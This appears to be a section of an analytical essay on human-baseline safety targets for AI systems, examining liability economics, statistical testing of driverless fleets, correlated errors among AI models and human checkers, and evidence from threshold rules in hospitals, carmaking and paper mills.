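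Developers might also stop at parity without any shield, because they don't weigh costs against earnings. A satisficing developer that aims for 0.5 will stop there even if *m* is 8, though this costs it 0.45 in profit. One way to tell the two kinds of developer apart is to see how they respond when *m* changes. If *m* falls from 8 to 7, a profit-maximising developer drops from 0.8 to 0.7, while the satisficer stays at 0.5.

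But satisficing doesn't imply a permanent stop. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon suggested that people raise their aspirations when they find satisfactory options easily and lower them when they don't. A developer that reached the human baseline ahead of schedule would aim higher, and one that struggled for years might settle for less. The developer would stop permanently at parity only if an official target fixed its aspiration there.

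*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a third way developers can end up at the threshold, which requires neither a shield nor a satisficer. One company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue and the work. Suppose they would reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and a regulator then requires the second company to reach 0.4. The first company can now do less, knowing that the second must make up the difference. The second raises safety to 0.4 and stops there.

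The paper proves that some minimum below the unregulated level always has this effect when the companies share revenue and effort, and that the effect occurs only when the companies do the least the rule allows. A target below what a developer would choose anyway is useless in the one-developer model, but it can do harm when there are two developers. This is a reason to check who else contributes to a system's safety before setting a low minimum for one developer.

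### Liability on top of a minimum

If victims can still sue a developer that meets the minimum, liability may push it further. Shavell (1983) works this out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Firms differ in the harm *h* that an accident would cause. Each firm knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. A firm that faces liability alone chooses the amount of care *x* that minimises

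*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *q* the chance that the victims sue, and *y* the firm's assets. If victims always sue and the firm can pay in full, it takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

When firms face both a safety standard and liability for harm, each firm takes as much care as the standard requires, or more if liability makes more care worthwhile. The more dangerous firms therefore exceed the standard if they expect to pay for enough of the harm.

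Shavell therefore concludes that a regulator should set the standard at the level that suits the average firm if courts do not also hold firms liable for harm. If liability is strong enough to push some firms past that level, the regulator should set the standard lower, because the reduction affects only the less dangerous firms. Parity is therefore easier to defend as a minimum where victims can sue, and protecting compliant firms from liability would weaken the case for it.

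The term min(*h*, *y*) also matters to the correlation claim. A company with assets of $100 million can lose no more than that, whether a faulty update does $100 million or $300 million of damage in an afternoon. Liability therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the largest simultaneous failures, unless its insurer requires it to. The same would be true without a human-baseline target.

Customers are another possible source of *m*, but only if they can tell which developer is safer. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of restaurants that face no liability for food poisoning. If diners know only the average risk across restaurants, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen properly can't charge more for its meals, so no restaurant has a reason to do so. People choosing between driverless taxis may likewise know the average risk but not the risk of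 each developer's taxis.

The same article describes a problem that remains even when everyone takes due care. Taxi drivers who meet the standard under a negligence rule pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so fares leave out that cost and are too low. People then take too many rides, and more pedestrians get hurt. A driverless taxi company that met a fixed standard and paid for none of its remaining crashes would have the same incentive to expand. Under strict liability, the company would pay for those crashes, and its fares would rise to cover them.

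Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that ordinary strict liability works less well for crashes between two driverless cars. Suppose two owners, A and B, each lose $25,000 in a crash, for a social cost of $50,000. If each compensates the other, each still ends up $25,000 worse off, as if nobody were liable. A $1,000 safety feature that would prevent an average of 0.025 crashes a year is worth 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250 to society but only $625 to A, so A doesn't buy it.

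Making the manufacturer strictly liable to the other car's owner doesn't solve this. The manufacturer would recover the cost by charging its customers a fee per mile, and each customer would still bear only half the cost of a crash. A fault-based rule would make manufacturers build cars with the right level of safety, but their customers would drive too much. In Shavell's example, an extra 1,000 miles in one of these safer cars causes $625 of expected harm, and the person travelling bears $312.50 of it.

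Under the proposed solution, the liable party would pay the damages to the state. A would then bear the loss to A's own car and pay $25,000 for B's, and so would take the full $50,000 into account. This incentive would apply to every precaution, including ones that are hard for courts to judge, such as making sensors able to detect black ice. It would also apply at every level of safety, so a developer would have no special reason to stop at parity.

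Two owners who hid a crash would save $50,000 between them, so the scheme would depend on cars reporting crashes automatically. The model also assumes that all cars are autonomous, that buyers know how safe each one is and that every accident involves exactly two cars. The result that strict liability makes no difference doesn't apply when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, because the pedestrian isn't buying a car and paying the manufacturer's fee. For those crashes, ordinary strict liability would give developers an incentive to improve safety.

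### Precautions the target leaves out

Safety has many parts, and a standard usually covers only some of them. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. This affects the risk of a crash, but a court cannot find out how often a driver looked, so negligence law gives drivers no reason to look more often.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a more general version in a 1991 article on employees with several tasks. If an employer pays for the one result it can measure, and the tasks compete for the employee's time, the employee will shift effort to that result from the other tasks. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out. In some cases the employer does best to offer no bonus.

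The threshold model can be extended in the same way. Let *a* be effort on injury crashes, which the target counts, and *u* effort on harms it doesn't count, such as blocked crosswalks. Each kind of effort earns the developer 3 per unit, and the total cost is 5*a*² + 5*u*² + 5*au*. The last term is there because the same engineers do both jobs. Without a target, the developer chooses 0.2 of each. If meeting a target of *a* = 0.5 brings a large enough benefit, the developer raises *a* to 0.5. The marginal cost of *u* is then 10*u* + 2.5, which equals 3 when *u* is 0.05, so the developer reduces *u* from 0.2 to 0.05.

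The target raises effort on injuries from 0.2 to 0.5 and cuts effort on everything else by three-quarters. A target could therefore contribute to a strange mix of failures even while it makes the system safer overall. The effect depends on the last term in the cost function. If separate teams with separate budgets do the two jobs, that term is zero and the target does not change *u*. If work on each job helps the other, as when better cameras reduce both kinds of harm, the target could also raise *u*.

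### Uncertain standards and overshoot

Developers often don't know exactly where the threshold is. This can make them overshoot, because a margin of safety raises their chance of passing.

With *m* = 2 and *B* = 1, the weak developer's choice depends on how uncertain the target is, even if the average target stays at 0.5. If it knows that the target is 0.5, it chooses 0.5. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, it chooses 0.6. Within that range, each extra 0.01 of safety adds five percentage points to its chance of collecting *B*, which is worth 0.05. The same step also gains 0.02 from *m* and costs at most 0.06. But if the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each step adds only one percentage point, and the developer stops at 0.3.

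Calfee and Craswell (1985) derived the general result for defendants in court in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. They let *x* stand for the risk a defendant creates, so a higher *x* is worse. *L*(*x*) is the expected harm and *F*(*x*) the probability that a court finds the defendant liable. At the best level of risk for society, *x*\*, taking slightly more risk changes the defendant's expected profit by

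[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*).

The first term is the incentive to take more risk because the court may not find the defendant liable. The second is the incentive to take less risk, because more risk makes the defendant more likely to have to pay for the whole harm. If the second term is larger, the defendant takes less risk than is best for society. The defendant is most likely to take too much risk when the best level of risk is close to zero, because there is then little harm to pay for. Defendants also take too much risk if courts charge them only for the harm beyond what a compliant defendant would have caused, because the second term then disappears.

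The vagueness of "careful and competent" may therefore lead some developers to build cars safer than the British government would require. The effect is probably weaker for an approval than for a lawsuit, because a company can ask the authority what it requires and reapply if it is turned down. A regulator that publishes an exact number should reduce this kind of overshoot, but not the kind that comes from a high *m*.

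A precise number would still leave the uncertainty of measurement. Kalra's figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate has a probability *R* = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ of getting through any one mile without a death, and *R*ⁿ of getting through *n* miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is at least this safe, it has to drive so far without a death that a fleet at the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

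*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, when some people do die, takes roughly

*n* = *λ* [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*)]²

miles, where *H* is the human death rate and *λ* the fleet's. The two constants allow a 5% chance of calling a fleet better when it is only equal, and a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles. One with 5% fewer would need 215 billion. As *λ* approaches *H*, the denominator approaches zero and the number of miles rises without limit.

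If a regulator demands statistical proof that a system is better than human, a developer whose system is exactly at parity can pass only by luck, while one whose system is far better can pass much sooner. A fleet with half the human death rate would need to drive around 1.1 billion miles to pass by the same formula, though the formula is less accurate with so few deaths. Such a rule pushes developers past parity even though it formally requires only a slight improvement on human performance.

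A non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that a test will still accept, has the opposite effect. Kalra and Paddock say this kind of test might need fewer miles. By their formula, a fleet whose true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show that it is no more than 10% worse than they are, less than half the miles it would need to show that it is better.

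Customers, like regulators, can't detect a 5% improvement near parity, so a developer may earn nothing from it. An 80% reduction in crashes is much easier to notice. A developer's reputation may therefore benefit only from large improvements, which could keep a cautious developer near the human baseline while an ambitious one goes far beyond it. Liability rewards small improvements too, because a company that prevents a crash avoids the damages even if nobody can measure its crash rate.

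These mileage figures leave out what else a developer knows about its system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objected that no company would develop a car without good reasons to think it safe before it drove anywhere. The contributor would ask how much the test miles add to that earlier confidence. This question is more realistic and may take far fewer miles to answer, but the answer depends on how much confidence the engineering justified before testing.

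The human baseline also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock report that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got safer. A fleet that matched human drivers in 1994 and never improved would have had a death rate 59% higher than theirs by 2013. If the target follows current human driving, and human driving keeps getting safer, a developer has to keep improving its system to stay at parity.

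### Early release or delay

The best argument for parity as an entry rule comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND simulation study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared road deaths under a policy that allows driverless cars for consumer use once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths under policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison across 500 scenarios. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the scenarios differed in how the cars are introduced, how people adopt them and how they improve.

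Waiting to release autonomous vehicles did not reduce deaths over the long term in any of the conditions explored. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also resulted in fewer deaths over the short term in nearly all conditions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* gives the short term as 15 years and the long term as 30.

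Driverless cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers don't save many lives by themselves. The large savings come later, because RAND expects the cars to improve faster once they are on the road. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety agency, put the deaths in a single year at 35,200. If driverless cars replaced a fifth of all driving as soon as they went on sale, human drivers would otherwise have caused about 7,000 deaths a year in that share, and cars that were 10% safer would prevent about 700 of them.

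| Policy | Lives saved over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer, reach 75% after five years | 82,250 |
| Release now at 10% safer, never improve | 14,000 |
| Wait ten years, release at 75% safer | 52,500 |

Releasing the cars early saves about 30,000 more lives than waiting if they improve after release, but waiting saves 38,500 more if they don't. The second result contradicts RAND's long-term finding in favor of early release, so RAND's simulation must assume that cars released early keep improving or that the wait is very long. The simulation therefore can't serve as evidence against the claim that developers stop at the entry requirement, because someone who believes that claim will reject the assumption that favors early release.

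That person would still have to show that waiting saves more lives. A developer with no cars on the road has less data and less revenue, so its cars might take much longer than ten years to become 75% safer. In the example, if that took more than about 17 years, releasing cars that never improved would save more lives within the 20 years.

A regulator could combine these policies by admitting cars at parity, refusing them any compliance shield, and announcing in advance that the minimum will rise every few years. Fixing the dates and levels at the start would avoid the ratchet effect that Bevan and Hood describe.

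## The arithmetic and laboratory measurement of correlated errors

Two systems with the same average number of errors can carry very different risks, as in the example of 300 crashes in one afternoon. How much the risks differ depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

### One system, many decisions

Suppose a system makes *N* decisions a day, each with a probability *p* of error. Score each decision 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and if any two scores have a correlation of *r*, their covariance is *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the day's total is the sum of the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances:

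*Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.01, the average is 10 errors a day whatever *r* is. If the errors are independent, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. If *r* is 0.1, the variance is 100.9 times as large and the standard deviation is about 32.

Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect, because it applies to every pair of decisions and each decision is paired with 999 others. A system could have this correlation if, for example, it made no errors on ten days out of eleven and about 110 on the other.

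Suppose these errors are injuries, and the local hospital can treat 20 a day. If the injuries are independent, their number rarely exceeds the hospital's capacity, and about one person a year goes untreated. In the clustered pattern, 90 people go untreated every eleventh day, or about 3,000 a year. Both systems injure 3,650 people a year, so they would count as equally safe under a target for yearly injuries.

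Clustering also matters when nobody else can take over, as when a fleet's cars all stop in traffic together, which driverless taxis in San Francisco and Wuhan have done. It matters too when the errors all fall on the same person, who might cope with one refused loan but not with ten. Clustering hardly matters if the errors are small overcharges on electricity bills. It may even help, because a company will probably notice 110 wrong bills in a day sooner than 10.

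Sharing software is not enough to make *r* large. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a language model tends to get particular questions right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable tendency when answers were drawn independently, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. This fits Schneier and Sanders's remark that a chatbot's errors do not cluster by subject. By analogy, a thousand cars running the same software in different situations may err almost independently until something affects all of them at once, such as an update or a power cut.

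### Two checkers, one case

A different correlation matters when two checkers look at the same case. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the problems, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term is the overlap expected by chance and the second is the covariance. For two checkers who each miss 20%, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, which is 4% if their errors are independent and 12% if the correlation is 0.5.

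People who argue for adding AI to a human team often assume that the AI's errors are independent of the humans' errors. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates that a laboratory worker who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70% would together miss only 6%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 15%, and the AI would prevent about a quarter of the worker's misses instead of 70%. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, and such deference seems likely in any workplace where the AI is usually right.

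Replacing one of two people with an AI can therefore help or hurt, and we can't tell which from the AI's error rate alone. In this invented example, the first checker is always a person who misses 20%.

| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| AI with similar blind spots | 15% | 0.8 | 14% |
| AI with different blind spots | 30% | 0.1 | 8% |

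A hospital that applies a human-baseline target to the AI alone could approve an AI that makes a radiologist-AI pair perform worse and reject one that makes the pair perform better. The hospital therefore needs to know which cancers the radiologist and the AI each miss, as well as how many.

When either checker can raise an alarm, less overlap between their errors means more false alarms. Two checkers who each raise false alarms on 10% of healthy cases will together raise them on 14.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and on 19% if their errors are independent.

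The mix of failures can by itself correlate checkers' errors, even if their misses are independent within each kind of hazard. Suppose that of 1,000 road hazards, 900 are ordinary and 100 are strange. A person misses 10% of each kind, or 100 in all. An AI misses 10 of the ordinary hazards and 90 of the strange ones, so it also misses 100 and is exactly at parity.

Two people would jointly miss 10 hazards, and so would a person and an AI. Two AIs from different developers would jointly miss 81, nearly all of them strange. At parity, pairing a person with an AI therefore works as well as pairing two people, but pairing two AIs works much worse.

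### Monoculture and the people it fails

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual objection to it is an analogy to farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that has no variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

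In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate one from a vendor's algorithm, which gives every firm the same list. Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally mediocre. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 54%, 28% and 18%.

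If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on its list, so one of them gets the outstanding candidate 82% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm gets her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter chooses between her and one other person, and picks her 65% of the time, so overall one of the firms hires her 82.5% of the time. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and the total quality of their hires falls slightly.

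The loss in this example is tiny, and a much more accurate algorithm would produce a gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much welfare such a hiring market can lose and concludes that the risk is not grave. The theorem still matters for human baselines because an algorithm can outperform recruiters in a test at one firm and do worse than them once every firm uses it.

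*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures outcome homogenisation, which occurs when the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would overlap on 1% of people. If they actually overlap on 3%, the ratio is 3.

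They tested whether shared training data raises this ratio, using American census records and German credit records. They compared models for different tasks trained on the same people's records with models each trained on a separate sample. The error rates were almost identical, but the models that shared records were generally more likely to fail the same people.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects on how much models' errors overlapped. In tests on photographs of celebrities, Bommasani and colleagues found the most overlap among models trained from scratch, where they had expected the least.

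In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken, at least for hiring. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. When the firms share an algorithm, the first firm's runner-up is the next firm's top choice.

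This argument is convincing where the number of places is fixed, but most safety decisions have no such limit. If every clinic uses the same software, a patient it wrongly clears gains nothing from a second opinion, and no other patient benefits in their place. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that more people miss out under monoculture if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score.

### How alike are AI models' errors?

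*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One dataset had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If the models had picked at random among those options, they would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

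Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so plain agreement is a poor guide. They therefore calculate

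*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is 0 for models no more alike than their accuracy implies. (Their version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.) They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy.

Better models can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated, because they fail less often overall. Suppose two models' error rates fall from 40% to 10% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Both will be wrong on 6% of questions, down from 21%, but the second model will catch only 36% of the first one's errors, down from 48%. At parity, AIs and humans have the same error rate by definition, so if two AIs fail together more often than two people do, it is entirely because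 the AIs' errors are more correlated.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, around 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. When each firm could hire only one person, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms shared a single model, because the favourites had more offers to choose from. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike.

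*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) is the main challenge to these findings. (Garg also worked on the 2025 study.) When the three researchers adjusted for the estimated difficulty of each question, most of the excess similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. On this view, models look alike mainly because they all fail the hard questions.

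However, the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model in the sample shares looks the same as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, those models did not appear correlated at all. The correlation emerged as the researchers added models from other companies.

In the example of the strange road hazards, an analyst who controlled for the kind of hazard would find no correlation between the two AIs' errors, yet the AIs would still miss 81 hazards together. A comparison with a human baseline depends largely on whether people find the same cases hard.

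In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, and measured each pair's difficulty using labels from 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli converts the average correlation, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges by dividing the panel size, *k*, by the bracketed term in the variance formula, which gives *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. With *r* at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Across three sets of items, how hard the items were for humans explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. Item difficulty is therefore part of the explanation,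 but the models also seem to share weaknesses of their own. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller reduction, from ten judges to the equivalent of 3.5 independent ones.

An average over pairs can hide how often every model fails at once. Suppose three checkers are each wrong half the time and every pair is independent. All three could still be wrong together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and 17 of the problems (5.2%) defeated every model. The rate predicted from the correlations between pairs was 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, but the low end of Chen's 95% range, 3.0%, is still above the prediction.

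Buying models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. That share depended more on how often each model was wrong than on which family it came from.

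None of these experiments involved a human-baseline target. The models had become alike without one, probably because their developers use similar data and methods.

### People share errors too

Human errors are not independent either. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-defence program without consulting each other. They ran the programs on a million test cases, and the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

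*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, against 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which can lead people to make mistakes too. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million cases to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

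People also share training, working hours and rules. A long night shift tires all the staff on a ward, and if a clinical guideline omits a symptom, the doctors who follow it may all miss the same patients. Content moderators who use one rulebook, or platforms that use one database of banned images, can also make the same mistakes.

The correlation among AI systems should be compared with the correlation among people, not with perfect independence. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between four and six independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison favors people because Kohli treated the majority human answer as correct, which means that an error most people shared would not count as an error.

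*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a larger gap. Three models forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. However, Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, so a surprising outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. By this measure, if one person always answered 50% and another always answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated. AI models' errors are probably more correlated than people's, but by less than Spiro's figures suggest.

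Teams of people and models do somewhat better than teams of models alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and a model 65.3%, so they were near parity. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. The correlation between people's and models' errors is hard to remove. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes attempts to prompt models to make different errors from people. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative.

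Shared errors do have one advantage, because a single software fix can remove them everywhere, while no single fix can help thousands of drivers who each crash for their own reasons. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about discrimination, which is easier to trace to one algorithm than to the interplay of many. Suppose one fault causes all the bad days of the system that injures 110 people every eleventh day. If engineers repair it after the first bad day, the year's injuries fall from 3,650 to 110.

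A developer still short of its target therefore has good reason to look for shared faults first, but once it reaches parity, the target no longer gives it that reason.

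## Evidence from targets outside AI

Few AI developers have worked under a binding human-baseline target, so the best measurements of how organisations behave near a threshold come from older fields. Hospitals, carmakers, paper mills and drug companies have worked under numerical minimums for decades, and some have produced millions of results.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

From December 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of their patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. By 2011, a hospital that missed it in a given week also paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

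Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between 2011 and 2013. The number of patients leaving spikes just before the four-hour mark. The economists had no direct comparison to show what waiting times would have been without the target, because nobody had kept systematic records before 2004 and every hospital in England had the same target.

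They estimated the missing figures with the bunching method. They counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval and fitted the equation

*c*ⱼ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*w*ⱼ + *β*₂*w*ⱼ² + … + *β*₁₀*w*ⱼ¹⁰ + *γ*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is the number of patients in interval *j* and *w*ⱼ is the waiting time at the end of it. The last term, *γ*ⱼ, is a separate adjustment for each interval in a window around four hours, and is zero everywhere else. It absorbs whatever the target did inside the window, so the *β* terms describe a smooth curve that depends only on patients outside it. Reading that curve across the window gives the number of patients who would have left in each interval without the target.

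The window starts at 180 minutes, where the counts visibly change. The economists extended its end until the number of extra patients leaving before four hours equalled the number missing afterwards, which happened at 400 minutes. If the curve predicts that 1,000 patients will leave in the last ten minutes before the deadline and 3,000 do, the method treats the extra 2,000 as people who would otherwise have left later.

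By this estimate, the target cut the average wait by 21 minutes for patients inside the window and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after the deadline to before it. Hospitals achieved some of this by admitting people to a ward to end their recorded wait. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, but the extra admissions led to no detectable increase in procedures or days in hospital. They raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%.

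Patient deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, even though the target seems to have distorted behaviour in a typical way. The reduction shrank to 3% after a year.

Estimating the effect on deaths takes a further step, because patients with longer waits tend to be sicker. Shortening some of their waits to under four hours would raise the death rate among patients within the deadline even if the target harmed nobody. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate they would expect from this shift alone and compared it with the actual one. The calculation assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of everyone who would have waited more than four hours. They tested this assumption on four characteristics that doctors cannot change during a visit. It held for age and arrival by ambulance, but not for sex or previous illness. The hurried patients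 had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was.

Shorter waits seem to explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Patients with the most dangerous conditions had the largest cuts in both waiting and deaths, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were full, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, yet the effect on deaths stayed much the same. According to a VoxEU column about the study, this is strong evidence but not proof of cause. A 14% fall in deaths is also large for a 21-minute cut in waiting, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

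Bevan and Hood argued that a threshold lets those who are already past it slip back. In a hospital with a four-hour target, this would mean that patients who could have left after two hours wait for three and a half. Gruber and colleagues tested this by checking whether new arrivals waited longer when many other patients were about to reach four hours. Patients likely to leave within three hours did not wait longer, but those likely to need between three and four hours did, because staff turned to the more urgent cases. The target therefore seems to have delayed some patients who had time to spare, though it mainly sped up care for those who would have waited more than four hours.

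The estimate covers only what would happen if the deadline were suddenly removed and the hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had acquired to meet it. It doesn't measure how English emergency care would have developed over ten years without a target, which is closer to what critics of parity want to know.

### Cars that only just qualify

Sallee and Slemrod (2012, *Car notches*) studied two American rules under which a tiny change in fuel economy can make a large difference to the carmaker. A car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon incurs a $1,000 gas guzzler tax, while one rated at 22.5 incurs none. Official fuel-economy labels round to the nearest whole number, so 29.5 appears as 30. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers fine-tuned their ratings to land just above these cutoffs.

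Japan's fuel-economy standards set an easier target for heavier cars, and the target falls in steps, so a carmaker can sometimes comply by adding weight. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) sorted every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 into 10-kilogram intervals and found more than twice as many models at each step as in the intervals around it. They estimate that carmakers made 10% of models heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. The extra weight increased fuel use, which the rule was meant to reduce, and made the cars more dangerous to everyone outside them. Ito and Sallee put the cost to society at roughly $1 billion a year.

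When the government introduced a new set of steps in 2009, the clusters moved to them. The clusters would not have moved if an engineering limit on weight had caused them.

These studies show that companies can hit a threshold very accurately when they know where it is and control the measured quantity. They don't show how much better or worse the cars would have been without the threshold. Engineers might have raised a car rated at 22.5 from 22.2, or let it slip from 22.8.

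*Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2012) estimates that the fuel economy of cars in the United States could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. It rose by much less, because carmakers used much of the technological progress to build heavier and more powerful cars. For most of this period the American standard for passenger cars was a flat 27.5 miles per gallon.

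This differs from the stopping that critics of parity usually describe, because engineers kept making progress but carmakers used it for something other than fuel economy. A driverless-car company could likewise use better software to drive faster, operate in harder cities or make do with cheaper sensors while its crash rate stayed the same. The flat standard was only one reason, as petrol was also cheap and buyers liked powerful cars. When petrol prices rose by more than 70% between 2004 and 2008, the fuel economy of new cars rose by about 10%. Standards for light trucks also tightened a little in those years, but the improvement suggests that buyers can push carmakers past a minimum when they have a reason to care.

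### Paper mills that stayed far below the limit

In the early 1990s, American pulp and paper mills went well beyond what their permits required, discharging on average only about half the oxygen-depleting waste allowed.

Mills discharge less than their permits allow partly because their discharges vary. Suppose a permit allows 100 units a month, and a mill's monthly discharge has a standard deviation of 20. If the mill aimed for an average of 100, it would violate its permit about every other month. To keep the risk of a violation down to 1% in any month, it has to aim for an average of about 53. So even a mill that cared only about avoiding fines would discharge well below its limit on average.

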